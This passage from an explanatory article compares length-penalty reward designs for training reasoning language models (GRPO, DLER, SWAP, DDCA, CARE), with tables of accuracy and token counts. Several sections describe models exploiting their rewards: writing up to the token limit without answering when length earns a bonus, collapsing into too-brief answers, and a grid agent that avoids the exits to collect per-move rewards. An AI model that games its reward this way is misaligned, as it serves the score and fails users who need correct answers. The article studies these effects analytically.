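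| Charge | Guess after 300 tokens | Reason for 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Only right answers | 0.190 | 0.307 |
| Every answer | 0.151 | 0.112 |

If the reward penalises every answer for its length, guessing is better than long reasoning, because the penalty also applies to the 40% of attempts in which long reasoning fails. If it penalises length only in correct answers, a failure is worth 0 at any length, as it is under a discount factor. When every answer is penalised, the model can increase its reward on a question it can't solve only by giving up quickly.

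Most of these experiments train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often 16. The algorithm gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It therefore compares each answer only with other answers to the same question.

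*Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the reward charges only right answers for length, training can discourage a long right answer even on a hard question where right answers are scarce. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, those 4 average 4,000 tokens, and the charge c is 0.0001 per token. The right answers earn 0.6 on average and the wrong ones 0, so the group's average is 0.15. A right answer of 9,000 tokens earns only 0.1, which is below that average, so training makes it less likely. If the algorithm scored correctness separately and compared lengths only among the right answers, the same answer would gain 0.75 for correctness and lose 0.5 for length. Its advantage before scaling would be 0.25, and training would reinforce it.

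### Collapse into very short answers

Peng and colleagues trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters on 2,470 past competition questions, with a simple charge on right answers. They then tested the models on benchmarks that included GSM8K (school word problems) and AIME 2025.

| Model and training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, original | 81.2% | 1,683 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
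| Trained without a length penalty | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| Trained with a plain penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| DeepScaleR, original | 86.9% | 1,700 | 31.1% | 8,301 |
| Trained without a length penalty | 87.2% | 1,424 | 30.8% | 7,994 |
| Trained with a plain penalty | 77.2% | 224 | 27.5% | 6,437 |

Peng and colleagues argue that a constant charge is too harsh on difficult questions, which need long answers, and too lenient on easy ones. The AIME scores fit the first claim, but the GSM8K scores contradict the second. On GSM8K, the easiest test, the penalty removed most of the text and lowered accuracy by nine or ten percentage points.

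The GRPO formula may explain this. If all the answers in a group are right, their rewards differ only because of length, so both the differences and their standard deviation are proportional to c. GRPO divides the differences by the standard deviation, which cancels c. Making the charge ten times smaller therefore doesn't weaken the pressure for brevity on questions the model always answers correctly. Normally the pressure would ease once very short answers started to be wrong, but the training set contained no school word problems, so nothing corrected the model when it became too brief on them.

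However, the collapse may increase the reward. For the first model, an accuracy of 76.1% with 421 tokens earns a higher reward than 85.1% with 1,921 tokens whenever the charge exceeds about 0.00007 per token, if right answers have about the average length. At that charge, a right answer is worth nothing at around 14,600 tokens, not far above the average length of the original model's AIME answers.

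### Reasoning that shrank and then grew

He, Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with a penalty for the length of each answer (*To Think or Not to Think*, September 2026). The reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the answer's length as a fraction of the 6,144-token limit.

The 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning became shorter at first, as intended, then grew longer again. Its correct responses kept getting shorter, but its wrong ones became much longer, and more of its responses ended without a recognisable answer. When it did answer, it was right about as often as before. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, stayed brief, with only a slight increase in length late in training. The smallest, with 1.7 billion, wrote less and less until its output abruptly collapsed after about 35 training steps, and its accuracy also fell.

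An agent that maximised this reward would never behave like the 4-billion-parameter model. The penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.05 at 300 tokens and 1 at the limit, which makes a long wrong answer the worst possible result. He and colleagues conjecture that continued pressure for brevity damaged the model's ability to complete a solution, and that it then produced incoherent text on more and more questions. They did not test this explanation directly.

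They also reversed the sign, so that length earned a reward. All three models soon wrote nearly as much as the limit allowed. The share of responses that reached an answer fell to about 35% for the smallest model and 40% for the largest, and the reasoning became more repetitive. Here the reward does explain much of the result, because writing to the limit without answering earns 1, almost as much as the 1.05 for a right answer in 300 tokens. The model is in a similar position to the grid agent that earned a reward for every move and so stayed away from both exits.

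He et al. question whether longer reasoning helps with difficult problems. They sampled 64 answers per problem and compared length with accuracy. Length made little difference on problems that a model got right more than three-quarters of the time or less than a quarter of the time. On the rest, accuracy was highest near the average length of the right answers and fell when answers were shorter or longer. This is only a correlation, since a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

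He and colleagues' own method, CARE, makes no assumption about difficulty. For each question, it sorts the 16 answers by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. The reward then favours shorter answers if the shorter half was more accurate, longer answers if the longer half was, and neither if they tie. He and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model with DAST, a rival method that adjusts its target length to the question's difficulty. Average accuracy fell from the original model's 52.7% to 44.1% with DAST, but rose to 57.4% with CARE.

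### Four designs compared

The simplest penalty is a cut-off. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer within 4,000 tokens and 0 otherwise, which is a deadline utility measured in tokens. It combined this reward with three changes to the training algorithm.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), penalises a correct answer only when it is longer than the median correct answer to the same question. The method, SWAP, divides the penalty among steps of about 350 tokens. After each step, it measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Most of the penalty goes to steps that don't raise this probability.

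DDCA, the decoupled method from Peng and colleagues, calculates one advantage for correctness and another for length, comparing lengths only among correct answers. It multiplies the length advantage by the fraction of answers that are correct, so if 2 answers out of 16 are correct, length counts for an eighth as much as it does when all are.

To separate the effect of a length penalty from that of the extra training, the table includes results from similar training without the penalty, where the papers report them. Each cell gives average accuracy and average tokens. The papers use different sets of tests, so accuracies are comparable only within a row.

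| Method and starting model | Original | Trained without a charge | Trained with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLER, DeepSeek 1.5B | 51.7%, 10,499 | – | 56.7%, 2,466 |
| DLER, DeepSeek 7B | 68.0%, 7,747 | – | 69.7%, 2,405 |
| SWAP, DeepSeek 1.5B | 47.7%, 9,775 | 52.5%, 5,726 | 53.4%, 3,486 |
| SWAP, DeepSeek 7B | 64.2%, 8,283 | – | 66.8%, 4,072 |
| DDCA, DeepSeek 1.5B | 65.0%, 6,612 | 68.1%, 6,061 | 68.5%, 4,908 |
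| DDCA, DeepScaleR 1.5B | 72.5%, 4,522 | 72.5%, 4,182 | 72.2%, 3,095 |
| CARE, Qwen3 4B | 52.7%, 11,078 | 54.8%, 7,767 | 57.4%, 6,907 |

Li and colleagues report that SWAP shortens reasoning by 64% and raises accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. Without the length penalty, the same training raised accuracy by 4.8 points and cut length by 41%. The penalty therefore explains little of the accuracy gain, though it removed a further 2,240 tokens without reducing overall accuracy. Dividing the penalty equally among the steps gave the same accuracy but used 4,676 tokens, about 1,200 more than aiming it at the less useful steps. The gains were uneven, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 23.5% to 23.3%.

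For CARE, too, most of the saving came from training without a length term. That training still capped each response at 6,144 tokens, and a response that reached the cap before giving an answer earned no reward. The comparison is therefore between a deadline alone and a deadline plus a charge or bonus for length.

DDCA preserved accuracy on the school problems, where the plain penalty had failed. DeepScaleR's answers to those problems fell from 1,700 tokens to 672, which matches the reduction of about 60% that Peng and colleagues report, but the other model's answers shortened by only 28%. On AIME 2025, DeepScaleR still lost a little accuracy, falling from 31.1% to 29.8%.

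*Your Models Have Thought Enough* addresses a different problem: a model can't learn from short answers if it never writes any. Hardly any of 500 answers to one problem were shorter than 1,000 tokens. During training, Han and colleagues cut some of the model's reasoning short, made it answer, and scored those attempts along with the complete ones. Right answers received a bonus that depended on their length relative to the shortest and longest right answers in the group. On a set of olympiad problems, this reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model's output by 46% and raised its accuracy by 4.6%.

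A model can also write many short answers in parallel in the time one long answer takes. The 7-billion-parameter DLER model could write 256 answers to an AIME question in 85 seconds, while the original model needed 93 seconds for one. For 83% of the questions, at least one of the 256 answers was right. That figure overstates the practical benefit unless there is a way to pick out the right answer.

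### Whether the penalty or the training is at fault

Liu and colleagues argue in *DLER* that models lose accuracy under a length penalty because of poor optimisation, and that the design of the penalty matters little. They identify three faults in the usual training method:

- A strict cut-off makes rewards erratic, which distorts the advantages. Scaling them by the standard deviation of the whole training batch, instead of each question's own group, stabilised accuracy and gained about 3% over ordinary GRPO at a similar length.
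- The algorithm limits how much one update can change the probability of a token. This limit often affected words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning, and the model stopped exploring. Raising the upper limit prevented this.
- At the start of training, all 16 answers to nearly half the questions earned 0, mostly because they were too long. Later, up to 40% of questions had only right answers. Liu and colleagues discarded both groups, since they skewed training towards easy questions and needlessly short answers.

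With all three changes and the same cut-off, the 7-billion-parameter model recovered the accuracy it had lost on AIME 2024. This is good evidence that the cut-off itself had not caused the loss. A comparison with SWAP also supports this. When Li and colleagues gave every step the same fixed charge, their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 25.2% on AIME 2024 with 3,264 tokens, below its original 26.7%. DLER raised the same kind of model's score from 29.8% to 34.4% with 3,551 tokens. The two papers' training methods differ in other ways, but an average of about 3,500 tokens was evidently enough to outperform the original model.

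Peng and colleagues argue that plain penalties fail for structural reasons, not because of poor tuning. They object first that wrong answers drag down the average against which right ones are compared. This is a fault of optimisation, because it concerns how the algorithm turns rewards into updates. Only their second objection, that a constant charge suits some questions and not others, concerns the penalty itself.

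Evidence also suggests that better training does not remove the trade-off between length and accuracy. Liu and colleagues tried several penalties with their improved method. Each gave a different balance, and none produced answers that were both shorter and more accurate than the rest. Li and colleagues varied the weight of SWAP's step rewards and found that accuracy on the AIME tests fell sharply once the weight passed about 0.4. When Liu and colleagues applied their method to a stronger model, Nemotron-8B, its AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They attribute the drop to the public training questions, which may have been too easy for the model. Adding only the largest quarter of the changes from training, scaled down, to the original model restored the score to 66.7% but made its answers somewhat longer.

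Accuracy alone can't show whether training with a charge for length has worked, because the charge is meant to trade some accuracy for shorter answers. If a model answers more briefly, is right less often and earns a higher reward, then training has worked, and a designer who dislikes the result should change the charge. If the reward also falls, or stays below what another simple policy would earn, the training is at fault. This happened with the wrong answers that He and colleagues saw grow longer, and with the model that always tested a file before running any code, even when running the code first would have earned more.
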